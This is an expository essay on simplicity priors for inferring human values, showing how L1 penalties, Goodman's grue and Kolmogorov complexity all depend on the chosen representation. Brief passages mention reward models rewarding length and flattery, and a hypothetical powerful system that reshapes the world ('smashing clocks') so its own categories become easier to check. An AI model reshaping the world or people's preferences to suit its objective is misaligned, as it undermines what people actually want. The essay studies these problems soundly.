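# Simplicity priors on values and their dependence on the chosen representation

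## What a simplicity prior on values is and why one is wanted

A simplicity prior on values is a rule for guessing what someone values when there is too little evidence to tell. In statistics, a prior is the probability a hypothesis has before the evidence comes in, and a simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with simpler descriptions. Researchers use rules like this, often without the name, when they infer a driver's goals from recordings of the driving or train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. But every description needs a representation, such as a vocabulary, a programming language or a set of coordinates, and the same values may take one line to describe in one representation and a thousand pages in another. Anyone who claims that human values are simple, or that they depend on only a few things, therefore needs to say which representation they are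 using.

### Why choices alone leave values open

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on language model answers. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, presumably because it was right. But that answer was also longer and more cautious, so the choice is equally consistent with a preference for length or caution.

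Some notation makes the problem exact. A reward function r assigns a number to each situation or action (here, to each answer) and serves as a model of what someone values. A feature is a measurable property of the thing under judgement, given as a number, such as its length. Write φ(x) for the list of features of an answer x. The commonest assumption is that reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

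To connect rewards with choices, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds, and a gap of 2 gives an 88% chance that the option with the higher reward is preferred. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them, and this ambiguity in the rewards is harmless.

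A reward model is a trained model that estimates a reward function, usually from people's choices between pairs of outputs. For language models, φ(x) typically comes from inside the network itself. Liu and colleagues list its size for several models, from 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. With φ held fixed, finding w is ordinary logistic regression on the differences φ(A) − φ(B). (In practice developers usually train the whole network along with w, so the features move too.)

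Suppose a person compares 100 pairs of answers. In each pair, the first answer contains two more correct statements than the second and is a hundred words longer. The person chooses the first answer 88 times. Let φ₁ be the number of correct statements and φ₂ the length in hundreds of words. A reward function with weights (1, 0) depends only on correctness, and one with weights (0, 2) depends only on length. Both give a gap of 2 and so predict that the person will choose the first answer 88% of the time, which means they fit the data equally well.

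The two rewards give opposite predictions for a new pair of answers, in which X makes three correct statements in 100 words and Y makes one in 200. Under the correctness reward, X scores 3 and Y scores 1, so the person should choose X 88% of the time. Under the length reward, X scores 2 and Y scores 4, so the person should choose X only 12% of the time. Infinitely many mixtures lie between these two rewards, since any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the old choices equally well. Another thousand comparisons of the same kind as the old ones would not rule out any of them.

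The example is artificial, but real reward models also favour length. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) lists it with keywords and flattery among the things they reward regardless of quality, and attributes part of the problem to limited preference data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that whether unlimited data would help depends on which comparisons people can make. Unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour in an environment would determine the reward of everything that can happen there, provided people's errors exactly followed the logistic model. A narrower set of comparisons would leave more of the reward function undetermined. Skalse and colleagues also conclude that when a learned reward function is used in an environment with very different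 reachable situations, the result depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some hypotheses over others.

Some of this looseness shows up in training runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings and got widely different scores for the same answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because the choice model doesn't fix the zero point of the scores and each run can settle on a different one. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to scarce data and the randomness of training.

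A learner that understood every choice a person had ever made would still have to extrapolate to situations that person had never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. For example, most people would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom but have never had occasion to show it. The learner would also have to extrapolate to technologies and catastrophes that have no precedent. To do this, it needs some assumption about how values relate to one another, and simplicity is an obvious candidate. De Font-Reaulx observes that prediction would be fairly easy if people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain.

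All of this concerns a rough model of values. If someone chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they choose A over C about 84% of the time, but real people may not. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies when a pattern of preferences has the form the model requires. The model does not imply that human values are literally a single number, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the word "reward" for lumping together preferences, goals, intents, desires and values. So a reward function might be simple because the modeller left out whatever was complicated.

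### How a prior becomes a penalty

In training, a prior on the weights turns into a penalty on them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of w given the choices is proportional to the probability of the choices given w, times the prior p(w). To find the most probable w, take logarithms and flip the sign. Training then minimises

−Σᵢ log σ(w·Δᵢ) − log p(w),

where Δᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i, preferred answer minus rejected one. The left-hand term measures how badly w fits the choices. What the other term does depends on the prior.

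A Laplace prior gives each weight the density p(wⱼ) = (1/2b)·e^(−|wⱼ|/b), which has a sharp peak at zero. Its negative logarithm is |wⱼ|/b plus a constant, so the prior adds an L1 penalty, (1/b)·Σ|wⱼ|, to the training loss. By the same steps, a Gaussian prior, the bell curve with variance s², adds an L2 penalty, (1/2s²)·Σwⱼ². A narrower prior means a heavier penalty. For ordinary regression with noise variance σ² (a number here, not the logistic function), *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) derives a coefficient of 2σ²/b on the L1 penalty, so noisier data also give the prior more influence.

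In the example of the 100 comparisons, suppose the penalty is light enough not to disturb the fit. The absolute weights sum to 1 for the correctness reward, 2 for the length reward, and something in between for the mixtures. L1 therefore selects the correctness reward, which gives length a weight of exactly zero. L2 spreads the weight across both features, giving weights near (0.8, 0.4), which predict that the person will take X about 77% of the time. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) describes the contrast as one between selection, in which L1 drops features, and shrinkage, in which L2 makes all the weights smaller.

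So far the L1 prior looks like good sense. But count length in tens of words instead of hundreds, and the length reward needs a weight of only 0.2 to make the same predictions as before. L1 now picks length. The person and the choices are the same; only the unit has changed. (Statisticians often rescale every feature to the same spread before they apply a penalty. That removes the dependence on units, though it makes the spread of the features in one particular dataset part of the prior.)

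The zeros also mean less than they may seem to, because they belong only to the single most probable w. *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) points out that the average over all the probable values of w is not sparse under a Laplace prior. A Laplace prior also gives probability zero to any weight being exactly zero. Someone who believes that most features have no bearing on a person's values should use a prior that gives a positive probability to a weight of exactly zero. Most people who add an L1 penalty probably don't believe this and want a manageable answer.

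The practice goes back at least to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), on recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, and their method for choosing among them includes an L1 penalty. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's behaviour is optimal and fully known, this method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. They recommend a Laplace or Gaussian prior for problems with "parsimonious reward structures", where most states carry negligible reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker restate the same objective, justify the penalty by the belief that a reward should be as sparse as possible, and describe tuning it as a way to find the "simplest" reward. In their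 main example, each feature is one square of a 16 × 16 grid, so a simple reward is one that few squares carry.

### Short, sparse and low-dimensional

That slide from "sparse" to "simple" is common, and a third idea, "low-dimensional", often comes along with it. They are separate claims.

Values have a short description if some short program or definition yields the right reward in every case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program (Kolmogorov complexity). The claim that values have a short description is neither true nor false until the program's language and allowed error are specified. Even people who like reward functions for their brevity disagree about the claim. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) suggests that objectives may be simpler than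 the means of achieving them, but that human objectives are probably still too complicated to write down by hand.

Values are sparse if only a few features have non-zero weight. Applying this definition requires choosing the list of features, how many count as few, and how small a weight counts as zero. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) takes the feature map as given and defines the true weights relative to it. *SparseRM* (2025) gets its features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express another network's activations as a combination of a few learned directions. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) traces each reward back to a small set of such features that people can name.

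Values are low-dimensional if many people's reward functions all lie near a space small enough that a few numbers can specify any one person's position in it. This definition depends on the choice of population, the larger space of possible rewards, and how close counts as near. (For one person with a linear reward the claim is trivial, since w is itself a single direction.) *LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025) models each person's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared basis reward functions, which leaves so few weights to learn that a handful of comparisons is enough for a new person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) build on the same form. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) cites empirical work suggesting that a small number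 of hidden factors often governs the variation between people. This evidence concerns only how people differ, so the values they all share could still be arbitrarily complex.

Values can easily have one of these properties without the others. With 4,096 features, a reward that puts weight 1 on every feature has a very short description but is as far from sparse as possible. A reward that depends only on the feature "what a wise judge would approve of" is perfectly sparse, but that feature is itself hard to specify. If 4,096 people each care about a different single feature, each person's values are sparse, yet together they span all 4,096 dimensions. If everyone's reward is instead a blend of the same two irregular directions, the population's values are two-dimensional, though hardly anyone's are sparse.

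### Two views of what such claims amount to

On one view, all of these claims are meaningless until someone chooses a representation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" is the classic example of how apparent simplicity depends on vocabulary, and the switch from hundreds of words to tens is a small case of this. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that defining a "reasonable" programming language is a long-standing open problem. Someone who holds this view can still use an L1 penalty for convenience or to express a hunch about which features matter, but would not count "human values are simple" as a claim about humans.

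The opposing view is that some representation is privileged because something other than the describer's taste singles it out. This might be the statistics of the data, the mechanism that produces the choices, or the concepts of the person doing the valuing. *SparseRM* appeals to interpretability studies that tie features such as truthfulness to a few prominent directions inside language models. De Font-Reaulx argues instead that people's values have a rational structure, in which most values serve more basic ones through beliefs about cause and effect. That is how a stranger can guess that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want the scorpion either. If either of these views is right, "few" and "simple" have a definite meaning, and claims that use them could turn out false.

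If a researcher picks a representation by trying out features until the reward comes out sparse, the sparsity is a result of that search. Anyone who defends a privileged representation therefore needs a reason for it that would have been just as good if the values had turned out dense. In the example of the 100 comparisons, this would be a reason to count in hundreds of words that doesn't come from already hoping the person cares about correctness.

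## Goodman's grue and the dependence of simplicity on vocabulary

Nelson Goodman set out the "grue" argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman raised a separate problem, which he called the new riddle of induction. People readily extend some regularities to new cases and never consider others that fit the evidence equally well, and Goodman asked what separates the two. He called a predicate "projectible" if it is legitimate to extend it in this way. Anyone who tries to extend a person's values from a few recorded choices to new situations faces the same question.

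### Grue and bleen

Pick some future time t. Goodman's two invented colour words then have these definitions:

- A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.
- A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green.

A stone can be grue without changing colour. For example, an emerald that stays in the ground until after t is grue if it was blue all along.

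Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green and, because t is still to come, also grue. So the evidence fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two disagree about every emerald that turns up after t. Most people would call the grue hypothesis more complicated, because it takes a condition to spell it out. Goodman's rejoinder was that someone brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would need a condition to spell out the ordinary words:

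- A thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.
- A thing is blue if someone examines it before t and it is bleen, or if nobody examines it before t and it is grue.

In the example from *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), a speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would express the claim that all emeralds are green by saying that they are grue before 1 January 2030 and bleen afterwards. Swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns each pair of definitions into the other. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, identifies this symmetry as what is new in the riddle.

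Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The evidence fits the green hypothesis and the grue hypothesis equally well.
2. Syntactic simplicity ranks hypotheses by the form of their sentences alone, for example by how many predicates and conditions they contain.
3. In the green/blue vocabulary, the green hypothesis takes one predicate and the grue hypothesis takes a conditional. In the grue/bleen vocabulary it is the other way round.
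4. Each vocabulary can express everything the other can, and the definitions that connect them have the same form in both directions. So no formal feature favours either vocabulary.
5. Therefore syntactic simplicity can't rank the two hypotheses until something other than syntax selects a vocabulary.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, treats grue as a small example of a trick that works on any theory. Suppose a theory consists of a dozen equations. We can rearrange each one so that its right-hand side is zero, square the left-hand sides, and call their sum Ξ. The whole theory then becomes one short hypothesis, "Ξ = 0". The trick works on values too. If we define "worth" as whatever number a person's reward function assigns, we can describe that person as caring only about worth.

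### The same construction with values

Suppose a person compares pairs of an assistant's replies, all concerning advice. In some pairs, one reply is helpful and the other is obedient. For example, the person asks for a particular spreadsheet formula, and one reply supplies it while the other supplies a different formula that does what the person needs. The person chooses the helpful reply in 88% of these pairs. Soon the assistant will also handle the person's money, but nobody has collected comparisons about that.

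Now define two new predicates that agree with the old ones on advice and swap elsewhere:

- An act is helpedient if it is advice and helpful, or if it is not advice and obedient.
- An act is obedful if it is advice and obedient, or if it is not advice and helpful.

The old predicates can be defined from the new ones in the same way. An act is helpful if it is advice and is helpedient, or if it is not advice and is obedful. It is obedient if it is advice and is obedful, or if it is not advice and is helpedient.

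Let the feature H equal 1 when an act is helpful and 0 otherwise, and let B do the same for obedient acts. Let H* and B* be the corresponding features for helpedient and obedful acts. Consider two candidate reward functions, r₁, which gives 2 points for helpfulness, and r₂, which gives 2 points for helpedience.

| Reward function | In terms of helpful and obedient | In terms of helpedient and obedful |
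|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2H | 2H* for advice, 2B* otherwise |
| r₂ | 2H for advice, 2B otherwise | 2H* |

The two rewards predict the recorded choices equally well. But when the assistant must choose between moving the money as instructed and moving it where it will do the person the most good, the probability that the person prefers the helpful act is 88% under r₁ and 12% under r₂.

How an L1 penalty breaks the tie depends on the vocabulary. A weighted sum can express a condition if we add a feature A, which equals 1 for advice and 0 otherwise, and include the products AH and AB alongside H and B. The absolute weights then sum to 2 for r₁ = 2H and to 6 for r₂ = 2B + 2AH − 2AB. If we build the features from H* and B* instead, the sums are 6 for r₁ and 2 for r₂. Rescaling every feature to the same spread resolved the choice between tens and hundreds of words, but it doesn't help here because H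 and H* are the same column of numbers in the recorded data.

A single comparison involving money would give some evidence for one of these two rewards over the other, much as observing one emerald after t would settle whether emeralds are green or grue. But there is always some further condition that has not yet varied in the data.

In the value version, unlike the emerald case, the grue-like hypothesis is reasonable. Many people want what r₂ describes, which is candour from an adviser and strict obedience from whoever moves their money. Even outside ethics, grue-like predicates sometimes project well. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015), which dismisses the riddle as a confusion, points out that a version of grue made from green and red, with the right date, works for autumn leaves. A prior that rejected every conditional predicate would be wrong about the leaves and about many people's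 values.

*Divergent preferences and meta preferences* applies the riddle to cases where the condition is something an AI system does. If the system takes action A, the person ends up with reward function R_A, and otherwise with R_¬A. It is always possible to write this as one reward function,

R = I_A·R_A + (1 − I_A)·R_¬A,

where I_A is 1 if the system takes action A and 0 if not. The essay argues that nothing in logic distinguishes this pieced-together R from a more natural one, such as a reward for pleasure. And the piecing matters. Multiply the R_¬A term by any positive number, and R predicts the same human behaviour as before, because the person only ever acts on one side of the fork. A system that maximised R, however, would choose a side partly by that number, which the person's behaviour doesn't reveal. The essay recommends consulting the person's preferences about their own preferences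 at such points. It also suggests that computational complexity could separate natural rewards from composite ones, though that requires a programming language to measure complexity in, and changing the language can shift the measurements (by a bounded amount).

### Objections about time and perception

Two related objections to "grue" depend on which predicates are taken as basic. The first is that its definition mentions a time and an act of examination, while "green" just names a colour. The second, which *Goodman's new riddle of induction* considers, is that "grue" is unnatural because its definition uses other predicates. But if "grue" and "bleen" are basic, the definition of "green" has to mention a time and use other predicates. Likewise, if "helpedient" and "obedful" are basic, the definition of "helpful" has to mention advice.

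Norton grants that the definitions are symmetrical but thinks the symmetry undermines the riddle. If the exchange of words extends to the whole of science, the two descriptions may well be two notations for the same facts, just as adding a constant to a gravitational potential changes nothing physical. (Adding 5 to every reward is a similar case.) The hypotheses would then not disagree, or would disagree about something nobody could state. If the exchange covers only part of science, some facts fall outside the symmetry, and a theory of induction can use them. For example, emeralds get their colour from traces of chromium or vanadium, and the date someone digs up a stone has no effect on its chemistry.

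Norton's account looks right as a defence of induction, but it does not support ranking hypotheses by length, because it relies on further facts to choose between them. For values, those facts would presumably be about the person. Suppose the condition in "helpedient" had been "appears in the researchers' dataset" instead of "is advice". Someone who has never heard of the dataset cannot make their preferences depend on what is in it, so that version of r₂ is a bad hypothesis in any vocabulary. People do notice when their money is involved, so this objection does not rule out the original r₂.

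A colour detector and a clock are enough to observe grue, as Scorzato says, so another common complaint, that people can see green but can't see grue, isn't quite true. There is a related difference, though, in the variant used in *Green emeralds grue diamonds*, where a grue object is green at some hours and blue at others. People can learn an object's colour without knowing the time, but they can hardly ever learn that it is "currently grue" without knowing both the time and the colour. Renaming the predicates doesn't change this, so the difference doesn't depend on vocabulary.

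How natural a category is depends on the world and on the observer. The essay imagines a planet with several green suns that never set and a blue sun that does. Diamonds there shine green until the blue sun rises and then shine blue. For the inhabitants, "grue" is an everyday word, and they can identify a grue diamond by its hardness without checking the colour or the time. The essay also warns anyone building such categories into an AI system that a powerful enough system could smash the clocks and put up bleen detectors everywhere, until bleen was easier to check than blue.

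Perception is an even worse guide for evaluative predicates. An observer can tell whether advice is obedient from the instruction and the reply alone, but to tell whether it is helpful, they have to know what the person needed and often what happened afterwards. If we projected whichever predicate was easier to detect, we would usually project "obedient" over "helpful", whatever the person wanted.

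### Entrenchment and natural kinds

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* remarks that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should expect clumsy descriptions and wrong predictions. Most replies to Goodman in effect propose an account of which concepts fit the world.

Goodman himself proposed that "green" is projectible because it is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of using it in successful predictions, while "grue" has no such record. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because the record might reflect only historical accident. Scorzato also doubts that anyone can say how to count past successes, such as whether an experiment someone repeats at home a thousand times a day outweighs one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. Scorzato's most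 damaging objection is that scientists prefer a new theory that is simple and accurate to an old one with many ad hoc corrections, even though the old one is more entrenched.

Applied to values, entrenchment would favour the terms a community already uses. English speakers have praised helpfulness for centuries and have never praised helpedience, so entrenchment would favour r₁. This is a sensible guess about a typical member of the community. But "green" became entrenched through predictions that came true, and it is much less clear what comparable success "chaste" or "dishonourable" has had. A learner with this prior would also tend to mistake a moral reformer for someone who holds conventional values with many exceptions.

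W. V. Quine, in "Natural Kinds" (1969), appealed to an innate sense of similarity, by which green things seem alike but a green thing and a blue thing don't, even if both are grue. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls this sense "one of man's animal endowments" and presumes that natural selection produced it because it led to reasonably successful expectations. Experience then revises it, and scientific theory eventually supplies standards of similarity far removed from the innate ones.

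The appeal to selection is weak because selection has acted only on the past. If t is still to come, ancestors who saw grue things as alike would have done just as well as those who saw green things as alike. The appeal to science has a different problem. Scorzato argues that it is very hard to say why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in the best current theories. That answer is circular if naturalness is supposed to explain which theories to prefer.

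Quine's idea may work better for people's values than for emeralds, because people's sense of similarity can affect what they value but not what color emeralds are. When a person first has to decide how an assistant should treat their money, they probably rely partly on which familiar cases it resembles. A learner that found the same cases similar would often reach the same answer, which is one reason to look for the representation in the person's own concepts. Still, an evolved sense of similarity may group strangers with enemies, and a person might reject that grouping on reflection. Biologists corrected the instinct to group whales with fish by learning more about whales, but it is much harder to say what would correct a grouping of right and wrong acts.

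### Natural properties

David Lewis thought the world itself determines which vocabulary is privileged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains that Lewis counted every set of actual and possible things as a property. Grue is therefore as genuine a property as green, and any two things have infinitely many properties in common. "Properties carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well," Lewis wrote. To identify the joints, he singled out an elite group of perfectly natural properties, which physics is supposed to discover. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to this group. Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* gives the example of negative charge, which Lewis would rank far above the property of being either negatively charged or a piece of a spoon.

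This deals with Ξ, because a theory now counts as simple only if it is short when all its basic predicates are perfectly natural, and Ξ is not perfectly natural. But it is unclear whether the length of a definition tracks naturalness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that question "entirely open". Philosophers also disagree about whether to accept perfectly natural properties at all. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to modify Lewis's accounts of laws and other matters so that they no longer need them.

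For values, a ranking by distance from physics gives strange results. The length of an answer is far easier to define in physical terms than its correctness, so in the example of the 100 comparisons, naturalness would favour the person who likes long answers over the person who likes true ones. It would probably also favour obedience over helpfulness. It does put "helpful" ahead of "helpedient" if "helpedient" can only be defined through "helpful", "obedient" and "advice". But the physical definition of "helpful" would already be enormous (some philosophers doubt that a usable one exists), and the extra clauses for "helpedient" might add comparatively little.

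The distinctions that are natural in Lewis's sense need not match the distinctions people care about. A defender of his approach could count some evaluative properties as elite, perhaps including goodness itself. That would give "simple values" a definite meaning, but the defender would need some way other than physics to find out which evaluative properties are elite.

### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that natural properties are convex regions of a conceptual space. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue, and things that are close together in it are similar. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points is also in it.

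Grue fails this test in a space with hue on one axis, where green runs from 4 to 6 and blue from 6 to 8, and time of first examination on the other. A stone of hue 5 first examined ten years before t is grue, and so is a stone of hue 7.5 first examined two years after t. The point halfway between them has hue 6.25 and a time four years before t. A stone at that point would be blue and examined before t, so it would not be grue. Green passes the test because any point between two green points also has a hue between 4 and 6.

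But convexity depends on the geometry of the space. We can replace hue with a coordinate that equals hue before t and 12 minus hue from t onwards, so that green and blue swap places at t. In the new space, the grue stones are exactly those between 4 and 6 at any time, so grue is convex, while green now splits in two. Gärdenfors's proposal therefore moves the problem from choosing predicates to choosing dimensions and distances, which is progress if and only if psychology or physics can settle that choice.

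Scorzato tries to settle them by applying the convexity requirement only to quantities that people measure directly, and only to the margin of error of a single measurement. A thermometer reading, for example, can't be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees". If someone measures an emerald's colour close to t, with some uncertainty about the exact time, the margin of error is one connected box in terms of colour and time, but it splits into separate regions in terms of grue and bleen. A detector that measured grue directly would have to be less precise than ordinary instruments or rely on new physical laws. Scorzato then defines a theory's complexity as the length of its shortest formulation, counting only logically equivalent formulations that preserve what people can measure and how precisely. "Ξ = 0" generally fails the measurement condition. Scorzato concedes that convexity alone isn't enough,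 because a crude rule with a long list of exceptions can be stated entirely in terms of convex properties.

For values, convexity in physical space is clearly the wrong requirement, because two routes around a lake may both be good while their average goes through the water. Convexity in a space of purposes might work better, but someone has to specify which purposes are close together, and that is already a large part of knowing what the person values.

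Scorzato's appeal to measurement is more promising, and one of the examples is social. A joke conspiracy theory holds that the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and that anyone who has supposedly lived there is lying. Its supporters could make the theory sound simple by inventing "Ξ-people", meaning everyone except supposed former residents of Bielefeld, and saying that Ξ-people rarely lie. But to use the concept throughout science without losing accuracy, they would need every survey on every subject to record whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld, and no survey does. "Helpedient" has a milder version of this problem, because every rating would have to record whether the act was advice.

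That obstacle is much weaker than the one facing a grue detector. A developer could give raters a page of instructions, ask them whether each act was helpedient, and probably get answers about as consistent as answers about helpfulness. Developers ask about helpfulness instead because they already think it is what people care about, and physical law has little to do with that choice.

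## Description length and the choice of programming language

A natural reply to Goodman is that we might do better to measure simplicity in a language that can express every hypothesis a computer could use, rather than in pairs of colour words. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program for an object by no more than a fixed number of bits. People who call a simplicity prior objective usually have this theorem in mind, but it supports that claim much less for values than it seems to.

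### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Let U be a machine that reads a program, which is a string of 0s and 1s, and either prints something or runs forever. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x relative to U is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

For a reward function, the relevant program is one that takes a description of a situation and returns the reward.

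Under Solomonoff's definition, a machine U is universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U(vp) = V(p) for all programs p. The string v is an interpreter that makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. Kolmogorov required only that U's shortest programs never be longer than another machine's by more than a constant, and *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes that every universal machine meets that condition.

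The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program for x on V, and let v be an interpreter for V that runs on U. Then U(vp) = V(p) = x, so K_U(x) ≤ |v| + K_V(x). Likewise, if u is an interpreter for U that runs on V, then K_V(x) ≤ |u| + K_U(x). Let c be the length of the longer interpreter. Then |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, and c is the same for every x because neither interpreter depends on x.

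*The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to drop the subscript and talk about *the* Kolmogorov complexity of a string. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This is a good policy for theorems, but a learner that has to guess what somebody values must pick a machine, because it needs probabilities for particular hypotheses.

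### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff turned description length into a prior. In one version, each hypothesis h gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K_U(h)), so every extra bit of description halves its prior probability.

Another version works directly on data. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains it roughly as the chance of producing the data by feeding U coin flips as its program. The prior probability of a string b is

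λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p that make U print a string beginning with b. A 10-bit program comes up by chance once in 1,024 tries, so a string gets a high probability if it has a short program or a great many longer ones. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is λ_U(b1)/λ_U(b). (Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than one. Neth rescales them.) A record of somebody's choices can be encoded as such a string, and then the prior predicts the next choice.

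The two versions assign the same probabilities to data, up to a constant factor. Not every similar-looking prior has such a bound. Lang (2025), in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, considers giving each hypothesis the probability that random code encodes it. Under that rule, changing the universal machine can change the weights of hypotheses by unbounded factors.

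The Solomonoff prior does not by itself explain why people expect emeralds to be green, because its predictions depend on the choice of programming language. Neth gives the example of a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and a condition. A prior based on Python should therefore favour another zero. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, the string that switches to ones has the shorter program. So after a long run of zeros, some Solomonoff priors predict a zero and others predict a one.

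### Fixing the machine before or after the object

By the invariance theorem, for any two machines there is a constant c such that the complexities they assign to any object differ by at most c. If we fix two machines and look at longer and longer sequences, the difference divided by the length of the sequence therefore goes to zero. But Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix one sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be "literally anything", because c depends on the machines.

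*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives a drastic example, in which s is the string of results from a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, there is almost certainly no program for s much shorter than s, so its prior probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s when its program is "0". When the program starts with 1, U_bad drops the 1 and runs the rest on U_nice. U_bad is also universal, but it gives s a probability above one half. For every other string, the shortest program on U_bad is at most one bit longer than on U_nice.

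The trick works on reward functions too. The reward function r₁ from earlier rewards helpfulness everywhere, while r₂ rewards helpfulness in advice and obedience in everything else. We can build a machine on which the program "0" computes r₂ and every other program must start with n ones. On that machine, the shortest program for r₂ is one bit long, and the shortest program for r₁ is n bits longer than before. By choosing n, we can make the prior odds in favour of r₂ as large as we like. The theorem still holds, because the constant grows with n.

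Anyone who asks whether human values are simple faces roughly this problem. Human values are one object (or one per person), and nobody fixed the language in advance. The constant becomes negligible only over a series of longer and longer objects, and human values don't form such a series.

Some claims about complexity hold in any everyday programming language. Suppose that the shortest Python program for human values had a billion bits, and that translating between Python and another everyday language took an interpreter of a hundred thousand bits. Human values would then be complicated in both languages, and it would be silly to object that complexity is relative. Sterkenburg (2018) similarly concedes in *Universal Prediction* that the theory can distinguish data whose complexity grows in proportion to their length from data whose complexity grows only with the logarithm of their length,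 even if the complexity of a single finite sequence is "meaningless". But the prior odds between two hypotheses depend on the difference in their lengths. If that difference is a few dozen bits and the interpreter is a hundred thousand bits long, the theorem doesn't determine which hypothesis the other language favours.

### Forty bits one way and sixty the other

Suppose r₁ is 40 bits shorter than r₂ in language A and 60 bits longer than r₂ in language B. Perhaps A has a short built-in command for "helpful" and B has one for "helpedient". Each extra bit halves the prior probability.

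| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of r₁ compared with r₂ | 40 bits shorter | 60 bits longer |
| Prior odds | 2⁴⁰ to 1 for r₁ (about 1.1 trillion to 1) | 2⁶⁰ to 1 for r₂ (about 1.2 quintillion to 1) |
| Observations of ratio 2 that bring the odds to even | 40 in favour of r₂ | 60 in favour of r₁ |
| Observations of ratio 2 that overturn the prior | 41 | 61 |

The lower rows follow from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

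posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each observation in turn

Each observation that is twice as probable under r₂ as under r₁ (a likelihood ratio of 2) cancels one bit of a prior that favours r₁. After 40 such observations, a learner who uses language A considers the two rewards equally probable, and one more makes r₂ twice as probable as r₁.

If one learner uses A, another uses B, and both see the same data, their odds always differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. They disagree about which reward is more probable until the net evidence exceeds 40 bits favoring r₂ or 60 bits favoring r₁.

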